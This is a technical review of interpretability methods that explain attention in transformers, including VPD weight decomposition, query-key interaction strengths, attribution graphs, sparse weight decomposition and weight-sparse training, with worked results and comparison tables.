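The toy model in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Its input is a sequence of 64 tokens, most of them random. A special marker token appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end, and the model has to predict the "answer", the token right after the first marker. As in textbook induction, the first head has to attend from the answer to the marker just before it, and the second from the final marker to the answer.

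SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix and used very few of them:

| Matrix | Subcomponents used | Where they are important |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 1 | The answer |
| First key | 1 | The first marker, occasionally other tokens |
| First value | 1 | The first marker |
| Second query | 1 | The final marker |
| Second key | 1 | The answer |
| Second value | 11 | The answer, about five at a time |

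Each head selects using one subcomponent in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. The second value matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to carry the identity of the answer, which could be any of 128 tokens.

The pair in the first layer matches tokens by position. The key subcomponent aligns each token with the positional encoding of the next one, so a query that contains its own position matches the token just before it. Leaving the position out of the answer's query reduced the answer's attention to the marker from 1.0 to 0.09.

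One pair is enough in the second layer because the marker is always the same token. The head only has to detect one yes-or-no property, whether a position follows a marker. By contrast, an induction head in a language model has to compare the identities of arbitrary tokens, and Lee and colleagues found that matching an object's identity in Llama 3.1 took 9 or 10 dimensions.

With only the important subcomponents left on, the toy model's predictions had a KL divergence of just 0.0001 from the original's. The attention pattern in the second layer also barely changed, with a divergence of 0.002, but in the first layer the divergence was 0.385. If the original head gave all its attention to one position, a divergence that large would mean the decomposed head gave that position a weight of only 0.68.

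The likely reason is that the researchers trained the decomposition only on the prediction at the final token. For that prediction, the first layer's attention matters only at the answer's position. Elsewhere, the first query matrix has almost no important subcomponents, and removing all its subcomponents leaves a query of zero. All the attention scores are then zero, so the head attends equally to everything. The original head may have behaved quite differently at those positions without affecting the final prediction. This explanation is incomplete, because it also applies to the second layer, where the patterns matched well.

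If this is the reason, the mismatch is harmless, and the decomposition correctly left out attention that had no effect. But the matching outputs don't prove this, because they could also match if the decomposed head attended differently at the answer's position and the second layer happened to produce the same output anyway. Lorsa has a similar problem, since its heads can reproduce a layer's output while attending to different positions.

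A weight decomposition at least makes the problem easier to check. The subcomponents add up almost exactly to the original matrices, so switching them all on restores the original attention pattern. A researcher can then remove the unimportant subcomponents and see at which positions the pattern changes. VPD also trains on the predictions at every position, which constrains more of the attention pattern.

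The same paper's decomposition of GPT-2 small, using two sentences about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods, provides less evidence about attention. To keep training from creating shortcuts in unused components, the researchers added losses that replace only a random selection of layers at a time, so that no shortcut can depend on a particular layer. Processing the two sentences required 96 subcomponents. Three of these were in the first MLP, two for the name "Kobe Bryant" and one for "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these three in the original model greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport and left unrelated facts largely unaffected.

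A small count of active subcomponents is hard to interpret in attention layers, because a head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every position and can still move information. The researchers therefore did not compare the sparsity of their result with that of pruning methods.

### The attention score as a sum over pairs of subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues studied the second attention layer of their language model in the most detail. They count from zero, so they call it layer 1 and number its six heads from 0 to 5. The layer has 15 live subcomponents in its query matrix, 48 in its key matrix, 226 in its value matrix and 97 in its output matrix.

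Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. The key subcomponent k:290 is active only on newlines and at the end of a text. The value subcomponent v:42 is active on words such as "and", "or" and "but", and v:178 mostly on words that place something in time, such as "December". Others respond to position in the sequence. For example, the query subcomponents q:149 and q:497 tend to be active just after the first token, a pattern the automatic labelling missed.

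The query matrix stacks the matrices of all six heads, with 128 rows for each. A query subcomponent $u_c v_c^\top$ therefore reads one direction $v_c$ of the residual stream and writes a vector with a separate part $u_c^h$ for each head $h$. Key subcomponents have the same form, and we can write their vectors with a tilde. Inserting both sums into the formula for the attention score gives

$$s^h(q,k) = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_q)\,\Big[(u_c^h)^\top R_\tau\, \tilde u_{c'}^h\Big]\,(\tilde v_{c'} \cdot x_k)$$

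The factors in round brackets depend on the text, because they measure how much of each direction is present at the two positions. The factor in square brackets depends only on the weights and on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, which enters through the rotation $R_\tau$.

The 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents form 720 pairs for each head and distance, and these pairs are the same for every text. A QK attribution may involve 10,000 pairs of active features for a single score, and the features change from text to text. The exact sum also includes terms for dead subcomponents and the remainder, which the decomposition treats as unnecessary. If they are unnecessary, the current token affects where all six heads attend through only 15 numbers, although each head could use 128.

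The rotation also gives the factor in square brackets a simple form. Rotary embeddings turn each pair of coordinates by its own angle $\theta_i$ per token, so

$$(u_c^h)^\top R_\tau\, \tilde u_{c'}^h = \sum_i \rho_i \cos(\theta_i \tau + \phi_i)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the product of the lengths of the two vectors within that pair of coordinates, and $\phi_i$ is the angle between them before any rotation. Suppose there are only two such pairs of coordinates, which turn by 1 and 0.25 radians per token, and both line up at a distance of 1. With lengths of 1, the sum is 2 for the previous token, 1.51 for the one before it and −0.26 at a distance of 4. A single pair of subcomponents can thus make a head attend to nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. (At a distance of 7, the sum rises again to 1.03. With dozens of different angles, the cosines are much less likely to line up again so soon.)

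To find the pairs that matter, Bushnaq and colleagues define a static interaction strength:

$$\text{static}^h_{c,c'}(\tau) = \epsilon_c\, \tilde\epsilon_{c'}\, \|v_c\|\,\|\tilde v_{c'}\|\; (u_c^h)^\top R_\tau\, \tilde u_{c'}^h$$

The formula includes the lengths of $v_c$ and $\tilde v_{c'}$ because doubling one vector of a subcomponent and halving the other leaves the subcomponent unchanged. The signs $\epsilon_c$ and $\tilde\epsilon_{c'}$ are 1 or −1, depending on whether the subcomponent's activation, $v_c \cdot x$, is positive or negative on average where the subcomponent is important. A positive strength therefore means the pair usually raises the score. Because every head has its own softmax, the researchers also standardise the strengths within each head before comparing heads.

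Some subcomponents seem to have one function when their activation is positive and another when it is negative, so a description that covers only one sign is inadequate.

The data-dependent interaction strength is the full term that a pair of weight components contributes to the attention score on a particular text. These terms sum to the score, so a researcher can subtract one, apply softmax again and see how the attention pattern changes. The interaction strength is the counterpart of a QK attribution, with weight components in place of features.

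### Attention to recent tokens

Head 1 gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend to it. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the two largest subcomponents in the query and key matrices, q:316 and k:329, which are important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. Their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and in other heads.

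The researchers first tested this by removing query subcomponents and measuring the heads' average attention at each distance. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends strongly to them. Removing other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect. On individual prompts, they also subtracted only the term for q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores. This eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly.

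Removing q:316 also removes its terms with the other 47 key subcomponents, so the first test alone does not show that the effect depends on k:329. Subtracting only the single term for q:316 and k:329 isolates the pair, but that evidence comes from individual prompts. Together, the two tests are good evidence that one pair of subcomponents produces this behaviour in several heads at once.

### Attention to syntax boundaries

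Because q:316 is almost always active, it can also raise the scores of a particular kind of token whatever the current token is. It does this with k:119, which is important on 16 percent of tokens, mainly punctuation marks, brackets and newlines, but also common words such as "the" and "and". The query-side bias has the same effect in QK attributions when it interacts with a key feature.

The interaction between q:316 and k:119 tends to be strongest at longer distances, and its range differs between heads. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while head 4 attends to boundaries much further back. In head 1, the pair seems to make boundary tokens attend more to themselves. The effect is mild in head 2, and head 3 seems to respond to a narrower set of boundaries.

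The researchers inferred these differences by computing the attention pattern that this pair would produce alone on example prompts and comparing it with the real one. This is weaker evidence than an ablation because other terms in the score may cancel the pair's effect. They suggest that information about the last boundary helps the model close brackets or continue a list, but confirming this would require tracing how later layers use that information.

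### From "is" back to "it" or "there"

Subcomponent q:308 best illustrates selection, because its importance depends on both a verb and the word the verb follows. It has a high activation on most linking verbs, such as "is", "was", "seems" and "exists", but it is usually important only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem". After "she" or "they", its importance is usually zero, even when its activation is high.

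The interactions of q:308 with key subcomponents explain the difference. The strongest are with k:218, which is active on "it", and k:485, which is most active on "there" but also responds to "here" and "it". If one of these words comes earlier in the text, the interaction raises that word's attention score enough to affect the output. Without such a word, q:308 has little to interact with, and removing it has no effect.

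The two key subcomponents partly overlap, because both respond to "it" in phrases like "it is unusual". But in a prompt containing "make it probable", only k:218 drew attention to "it".

This is a rough detector that responds to "it" both when the word refers to something ("it is mine") and when it does not ("it is raining"). A verb late in a text can also attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better model would probably have a better detector, but they don't know whether the model's size or the layer's early position limits this one.

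This behaviour is also much less spread out across heads than the other two behaviours. The interactions are strongest in head 3, with a small contribution from head 5 and almost none from the other heads.

### What the heads bring back

If several heads attend to the previous token, they may all copy the same information, or each may copy something different. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the heads' OV circuits overlap. For each head they computed

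$$M_h = (W_O^h W_V^h)^\top\, W_O^h W_V^h$$

which summarises the directions that the head reads and how strongly it reads them. The similarity of two heads is the cosine similarity of these matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\langle M_a, M_b \rangle}{\|M_a\|\,\|M_b\|}$$

If two heads each read two perpendicular directions equally strongly and share one of them, their similarity is 0.5. Multiplying the OV matrix and its transpose in the opposite order gives the same measure for the directions the heads write. Two random heads of this size have an expected similarity of 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or about 0.14. The researchers also weighted the directions by how much the activations vary along them, and simulated a separate random baseline for that case.

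The heads' read directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and their write directions overlapped about as much or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as a weak sign that different heads collect different information from the previous token. If so, the layer could bring back more than the 128 dimensions that fit through one head.

Even this weak sign may have little to do with attention to the previous token. The researchers restricted the data to positions where k:329 is important, but that includes 99.8 percent of tokens, so the restriction does little to isolate the behaviour, as they acknowledge. The measure mostly reflects what the heads can copy in general.

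The restriction is more useful for k:119. On k:119's tokens, the heads again read from rather different directions, but they write to somewhat more similar directions than random matrices would. Some value subcomponents still matter for every head. For example, v:984, which responds to punctuation and symbols, is among the five value subcomponents most closely aligned with what each of the six heads reads.

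The same four value subcomponents were the most likely to be important at positions where k:218 was important and at positions where k:485 was. Another, v:448, was associated only with k:485. Together, these value subcomponents seem to carry both grammatical information and content. This evidence is only correlational. It shows what is useful at a position that attracts attention, but not which head moved it or which later token received it.

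Studying movement as closely as selection would be a larger task, because multiplying out the OV circuit in the same way gives 21,922 (97 × 226) pairs of output and value subcomponents for each head, about 30 times the number of pairs that determine the score.

### How much of selection this explains

Goodfire, the company that developed VPD, overstates the case in its *Paper Summary* by writing that no earlier method could automatically identify attention computations that span several heads. The multi-token transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues found features that several heads carry, although they took the attention patterns from the original model. Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries for GPT-2 did describe selection, and they served all 12 heads in a layer. VPD's pairs have the advantage of being parts of the model's own weights, and they take the distance between tokens into account. But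 training finds only the subcomponents automatically. The researchers found the important pairs by studying plots of interaction strengths and reading examples.

The kind of selection involved is a more serious limitation:

| Behaviour | Subcomponents | Depends on the current token? | Depends on the attended token? | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens | q:316 and k:329 | Hardly | Hardly | Head 1 and several others |
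| Syntax boundaries | q:316 and k:119 | Hardly | Yes | Most heads |
| "Is" to "it" or "there" | q:308 with k:218 or k:485 | Yes | Yes | Head 3, and head 5 to a small extent |

If one subcomponent in a pair is nearly constant, the pair's term depends on the distance and at most one of the tokens, which removes much of the difficulty of explaining selection. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the vast majority of attention scores in this layer seem to involve at least one subcomponent that is always active. This may be why so few query subcomponents are enough. It also means that VPD's success in this layer is only limited evidence about selection that depends on both tokens.

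A subcomponent that is important on nearly every token is not sparse either. Sparsity helps separate computations used on different inputs, but does little to separate two computations used on every input. Subcomponent q:316 takes part in two behaviours, and it could combine others that no one has noticed.

The sparsity penalty also applies to single subcomponents, although selection depends on pairs. Six important query subcomponents and six important key subcomponents incur the same penalty as two and ten, but they form 36 pairs instead of 20. A low L0 therefore doesn't guarantee a short explanation of a score. A subcomponent's importance also doesn't identify its partner. If q:308 is important at "is", it must have interacted with some key, but a researcher has to examine the individual terms to find out which. VPD's method for grouping subcomponents cannot currently identify the partner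 either, because it only considers importances at the same position, and q:308 and k:218 are important at different positions.

VPD may also exaggerate how much computation the heads share, because it penalizes a subcomponent equally whether it affects one head or all six. If several heads read the same direction, using one subcomponent for all of them incurs a smaller penalty than using one per head, even if the heads use the direction for unrelated purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head, but they regard this only as weak evidence of shared computation. Ablating q:316 provides better evidence, because it reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads together. These results do not establish attention superposition in the strict sense, since three behaviours in a layer with six heads do not show that the layer performs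 more computations than it has heads.

It is also uncertain whether another run would find the same pairs, because VPD's subcomponents match poorly between runs with different random starts. A different set of subcomponents might still describe the same behaviours.

Cao and colleagues provide some evidence about selection that depends on both tokens. They used their own method to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, then studied heads involved in the indirect-object task. In an induction head, they found a query subcomponent active on names and a key subcomponent active on tokens following names. Deleting both from the weights suppressed the induction pattern. Another head helps steer copying away from the repeated name, and deleting a query-key pair of subcomponents there greatly reduced the attention it normally uses to do this.

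These deletions show that the subcomponents matter, but they don't isolate the pairs, because deleting a subcomponent also removes its other interactions. With an average of 32 active subcomponents per matrix at each token, an attention score has about a thousand terms. The pair in the induction head is also less specific than induction requires. It can explain why the head attends to a token that follows a name, but not why it attends to the one that follows "John" when the current token is "John". Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms may need a finer decomposition.

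In the language model decomposed with VPD, almost all the evidence on selection comes from one attention layer. That layer has by far the fewest live subcomponents of the four attention layers, so it may be the easiest to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet studied how subcomponents in different attention layers interact, which they would need to do to explain induction in this model.

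## Tracing circuits with weight components and with activation features

A prediction depends on many layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues also connect subcomponents across layers in attribution graphs. Like the graphs built on transcoders, each graph covers a single prompt. But its nodes can include query and key subcomponents, so it can show what made a head attend to a position as well as what the head moved from it.

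### Edges between weight components

A node is a subcomponent $c$ at one token position, with the activation $a_c = v_c^\top x$. The edge from a source $c'$ to a target $c$ is

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

where $g_{c'}$ is the causal importance of the source. The star means that the backward pass stops at every subcomponent other than the source. An ordinary derivative would include influence that reaches the target through other subcomponents, so an edge would mix direct and indirect effects. With the stops in place, an edge measures only the direct effect, which can still skip several layers because the residual stream carries information past them. The factor $g_{c'}$ removes sources that are active on the prompt but that the model doesn't need.

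Most edges stay within one token position. Those that cross positions run from key and value subcomponents at earlier tokens to output subcomponents at the current one. For queries and keys, the derivative passes through softmax, so when the softmax is saturated it can be close to zero even if the query or key matters to the output.

In the earlier example of a head with scores of 3 and 0, suppose one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together supply the whole score of 3, and a value subcomponent supplies the content. The value subcomponent gets an edge of 0.953, as it would with frozen attention. The query and key subcomponents, which a graph with frozen attention would leave out, each get an edge of 0.14. These two edges are far too small, because removing either subcomponent would lower the output by 0.453. The three edges also add up to about 1.22, more than the output of 0.953,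 so they are not shares of the output.

An edge from a query subcomponent also sums the effects of that subcomponent's interactions with all the keys. Like a causal importance, the edge doesn't show which key subcomponent produced the effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues also average these attributions over a large dataset. Unlike the global weights between transcoder features, the averages include routes through attention, weighted by where the heads attended on real text. Positive and negative effects can cancel in these averages, so they also average the absolute values.

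An attribution graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a prompt. It is not a full explanation, because nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. A full explanation would also have to describe how subcomponents combine in the MLP neurons and in softmax.

### "The princess lost her crown"

Even a simple prompt uses hundreds of subcomponents, because VPD's importances cover every prediction at every position. To study one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the subcomponents and train new importances for that prompt alone. The new loss rewards a high probability for a chosen token and penalises the importances. Only subcomponents that were already important at a position can stay in the graph.

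After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers pruned the graph for this prediction in two ways. The first required the prediction to hold under random masks and masks chosen by an adversary, as in VPD's own training, and left 150 subcomponents. The second used the importances directly as masks, so the prediction only had to hold with everything unimportant removed at once, and left six subcomponents.

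| Masks used in the test | Graph of 150 | Graph of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Importances used as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways, which match the strongest ones in the larger graph. The first starts at "princess" and passes through two subcomponents of the first MLP. A value subcomponent and an output subcomponent in the last attention layer then carry the result to "lost", where it raises the probability of "her". Removing that output subcomponent from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The second pathway starts at "lost" and passes through two subcomponents of the third MLP, which promote a pronoun after a verb.

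In the larger graph, the first pathway also has a key subcomponent at "princess". This key subcomponent and the query subcomponent it works with are both important on almost every token. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the head reads from "princess" because it generally attends to the previous token. Its attention doesn't appear to depend on finding a noun that could own a crown, but the content at that position does matter for choosing "her".

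The small graph leaves out even this simple selection, since none of its six subcomponents belongs to a query or key matrix. When the importances are used as masks, all query and key subcomponents are off, so every attention score should be zero and each head should attend equally to "The", "princess" and "lost". The value subcomponent is on only at "princess", so "lost" still receives its signal and no other values. The mask therefore makes the selection that the QK circuits make in the original model.

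A small circuit found by masking can thus reproduce a prediction without explaining where the heads attend. The absence of query or key parts from a circuit is not evidence that selecting positions to attend to was unimportant. The six subcomponents also work on a similar prompt, "The lady lost her crown", where they again predict "her". They carry information along a real route, but the circuit leaves out whatever normally attends to the right position and whatever suppresses competing predictions.

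When the importances serve as masks, both graphs also give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does. This is suspicious, because a faithful account of the computation should also reproduce the model's uncertainty. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits with masks. Adding random masks to the pruning did not help much. The resulting graph had 14 subcomponents, and its probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

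The gap between 150 and six subcomponents is partly due to settings, since the penalty on importances was about eleven times as large for the small graph. But on another prompt, where the penalty was only twice as large, the graphs still had 158 and 14 subcomponents, so most of the difference seems to come from the masks. The larger graph is also incomplete, because an adversary with only four steps lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

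Adversarial pruning gave a graph of 160 subcomponents for "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 reappear at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost". The subcomponents that carry femaleness are missing. The small prince graph has six subcomponents, like the small princess graph, but those that carry information from "prince" also respond in female contexts. Running the princess prompt with only the prince graph's six subcomponents gives "his", which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

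### Closing a bracket

The other prompt is "< u , v >", where the model has to close the angle bracket after "v". The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The graph for this prompt shows more about attention because the information passes through several attention layers.

In the second layer, the only query subcomponent at "v" is q:316, the nearly constant one described earlier. It interacts with two key subcomponents at "<": k:329, which draws attention to recent tokens, and k:119, which draws attention to syntax boundaries. The researchers had guessed that attention to boundaries helps the model close brackets, and this graph supports the guess. Removing the layer's output subcomponents at "v" lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015.

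In the third layer, selection depends more on context. Two query subcomponents at "v" receive strong attributions from the output of the previous attention layer, including from a subcomponent that is active in markup and code. These queries match key subcomponents that are active on opening brackets and other opening marks. The model thus seems to use information retrieved by the previous attention layer to decide where the third layer should attend. Removing the third layer's output subcomponents lowers the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer identifies which kind is needed.

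A graph with frozen attention could not include this step, because the information affects a query. Induction has a similar structure, except that the earlier head's output affects a key. The bracket prompt is a single example, and its attributions are local gradients, but it shows that weight components can represent one attention layer's effect on where another attends.

None of the query subcomponents in the graph seems to require a comma before the current token. This suggests that the model might also close the bracket straight after "u", and it does give ">" as its top prediction there, though with a probability of only 0.119.

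This prompt provides more evidence against simple masking. Removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents from the graph left the probability of ">" at about 1.000 with the importances as masks. Under adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 in the full model. Someone who relied on the first test would have concluded that this attention layer didn't matter.

### VPD against transcoders

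Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same four-layer model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose for a given number of active parts. VPD did better whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per rebuilt MLP output, or total active parameters.

However, only VPD had trained on the model's final output, so the researchers trained new transcoders on it as well. This raises the question of what each transcoder should read. It can read the original residual stream, or the stream that contains errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy, where lower is better:

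| Method | Reading the original stream | Reading the stream with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the stream with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders do as well as VPD or better when training and testing match, but transcoders fail badly when they don't. They seem to have learned both to imitate the MLPs and to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. VPD is stable because it keeps the original architecture and trains under many different partial removals.

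VPD is therefore more robust to changes in the surrounding network, but not clearly more accurate. Standard transcoders were more consistent between runs with different random starts. A feature in a per-layer transcoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with its best match in another run, compared with about 0.5 for the directions that VPD's subcomponents read or write. Transcoders trained on the final output were no more consistent than VPD. On an odd-one-out test like the one Cao and colleagues used, VPD scored about as well as standard transcoders once the researchers ignored very small importances.

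These results do not show which approach is better for attention, because the attention layers ran unchanged throughout the comparison. An ordinary transcoder could not have replaced them, since it processes each token separately. Lorsa, whose graphs also have nodes inside attention layers, or a dictionary of query and key features would be a more suitable comparison. A useful test, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not run, would compare how many pairs of weight components and how many pairs of features are needed to reproduce the same attention patterns.

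### Sparse connections instead of few active parts

A more recent method splits weight matrices in a different way. In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated a matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. If $h$ is an input to the matrix, written as a row, sparse weight decomposition (SWD) looks for

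$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h \,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B \text{ together}$$

In SWD, each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, which is a rank-one piece of the matrix. The unit reads from the few input coordinates where its column is nonzero and writes to the few output coordinates where its row is nonzero. A VPD subcomponent is also a rank-one piece, but it usually involves every coordinate. Only a few VPD subcomponents matter on each input, while all of SWD's units operate on every input.

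Solving for both factors exactly is impractical, so the algorithm alternates between them. It holds one fixed, fits the other by least squares, keeps only the largest entries, and then switches their roles. A last step refits the remaining entries of one factor. The method needs very little text because it uses no second network to predict which units matter and does no training through the rest of the model. A variant uses no text and approximates the matrix itself.

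To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues choose a task and rank the units by activation times gradient, where the gradient measures how each unit affects the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones. They then use new examples to test whether the top units are sufficient, by fixing all the others at their average activations, and whether they are necessary, by fixing the top units instead.

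#### Results for MLP matrices

Most direct comparisons with transcoders replaced a single MLP output matrix, although one replaced a whole MLP in GPT-2 small. For a single matrix in that model, Yan and colleagues fitted SWD on 16,384 tokens and trained the transcoders on about 2 million. Either replacement raised the model's cross-entropy by about 0.001 or less. SWD's circuits needed many fewer connections than the transcoders' circuits to reach the same sufficiency and necessity on four tasks, including the indirect-object task and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. The results were similar on three of the four tasks in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B.

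Counting connections favours SWD by design. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a transcoder feature that uses all of them has 3,840 connections. In the matched comparison, SWD had half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, spread over 768 units, or an average of 1,536 connections per unit. An SWD circuit would therefore have 60 percent fewer connections than a transcoder circuit with the same number of units. Yan and colleagues report that SWD's circuits also tend to have fewer units, which is better evidence of an advantage.

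Fewer connections don't necessarily make a unit easier to understand. An MLP neuron's coordinate has a definite role in the network because the neuron has its own nonlinearity, but the coordinates of the residual stream have no such role. Rotating them and undoing the rotation in the next matrix could turn a short list of connections into a long one, with little or no effect on the predictions.

Yan and colleagues' circuit tests also compare SWD with a variant of VPD, because the original never reached the required accuracy on this matrix, even after 1.6 billion tokens. Cao and colleagues also had poor results with VPD on single matrices in larger models, which adds to the evidence that the method is hard to transfer. The variant trains on the output of the matrix, without the masks that make VPD's pieces removable in any combination. SWD lacks this protection too. Its circuit tests fix units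 at their averages and never search for harmful combinations, so an SWD circuit could be incomplete in the same way as the six subcomponents for "princess".

#### Results for attention matrices

SWD's evidence on attention comes only from GPT-2 small, where Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once. The factors had 26.8 million nonzero entries, about a third as many as the weights they replaced. Errors built up across the layers, and the cross-entropy was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries to predict text, without adding connections, lowered it to 3.44.

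The fine-tuned model gave usable circuits on all four tasks. But these circuits combine units from attention and MLP matrices, so the main results don't show how well the attention units work on their own. Fine-tuning also weakens the method's main advantage, because it optimizes next-token prediction without requiring a match to the original matrices. The circuits therefore belong to a somewhat different model.

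The researchers compared this model with a transformer they had trained from scratch with sparse weights. The two had nearly the same cross-entropy and number of nonzero weights, but SWD used less than 1 percent as much text. Their circuits were about equally good on two tasks. On two others, the indirect-object task and one involving documentation in code, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch had almost no effect or even improved performance. But the researchers had let that model's circuits contain only MLP neurons. The indirect-object task depends heavily on attention heads in GPT-2, so this restriction may explain the failure.

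Yan and colleagues studied how one attention head selects tokens, choosing a head with strong interactions between query and key units. On one prompt, the attention patterns rebuilt from the sparse factors were close to the originals, with an average KL divergence of 0.04. Removing one query unit raised the divergence from the rebuilt patterns to 2.5 and moved much of the attention to the first token. A single unit can therefore control a head's attention on a prompt. But the test removed all of the unit's interactions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one query-key pair, and it covers only one hand-picked case. SWD also worked on one MLP matrix from a 27-billion-parameter model, but that isn't evidence about attention at that scale.

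### Training a model with sparse weights

Researchers can also train a model whose weights are sparse from the start, instead of splitting up a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore connect to only a few coordinates, which gives individual coordinates a meaning they lack in an ordinary model.

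To find a circuit, the researchers look for the smallest set of neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of a head's queries, keys or values) that can still do a simple task. The weight-sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar training loss. The first author, writing as leogao in *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, stresses that the circuits hold across a whole task and don't depend on one prompt.

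One of these circuits closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark. It uses two MLP neurons and two attention channels. The first neuron is active on both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal in its keys and the second's in its values, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

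This is a real case of the marker and content features from the earlier worked example. An attribution graph with frozen attention would give an edge only to the second neuron. In the sparse model, the two neurons are separate enough to read directly from the weights.

The head in this circuit still selects tokens in a simple way. Its query is nearly constant, as with q:316 in the model that VPD decomposed, so where it attends depends mainly on the earlier tokens. The circuit therefore does not test whether sparse weights can make attention equally clear when the head must compare two tokens that both vary.

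Sparse models also take far more computation to train and use. Yan and colleagues cite a figure of 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of similar ability. A circuit found in a sparse model also does not explain an existing model. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model whose internal representations are linked to those of an ordinary model, so that the sparse model could serve as a readable replacement. Draye and colleagues make attention sparse after training, which keeps the result much closer to the original model but leaves the query and key weights dense.

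Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained sparse transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Their results are a reason to be cautious about naming the heads in a circuit. When they compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero, the two models' ten most important heads overlapped strongly. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule determined which of them were included in the top ten. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was low in any case, and sometimes close to chance.

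### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods. Its last column lists the largest model in which researchers have used each method to study attention. They may have used the same method on MLPs in much larger models.

| Method | Explains selection | Explains movement | Handles behaviour spread over heads | Largest model tried for attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs with frozen attention | No | Yes | Adds the heads up without separating them | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
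| QK attributions with head loadings | Yes, for one pair of positions at a time | Yes | Partly, by listing the heads that carry an edge | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Multi-token transcoders | No | Yes | Yes | An 18-layer research model |
| Bilinear query-key dictionaries | Partly, since many features remain opaque | No | Partly, since heads in a layer share a dictionary | GPT-2 small |
| Lorsa | Only through its own attention patterns, which may differ from the model's | Yes | Yes | Llama-3.1-8B |
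| Singular vectors (ACC++) | Yes | No | No, it splits each head separately | Gemma-2 2B |
| VPD | Yes, but mostly for simple kinds of selection | Yes, in less detail | Yes | A model with 67 million parameters; poor results on one matrix of Qwen-3 8B |
| SWD | One query unit in one head | Not tested separately | Not tested | GPT-2 small |
| Training with sparse weights | Yes, in small circuits for narrow tasks | Yes, in the same circuits | Not tested | About 416 million parameters |
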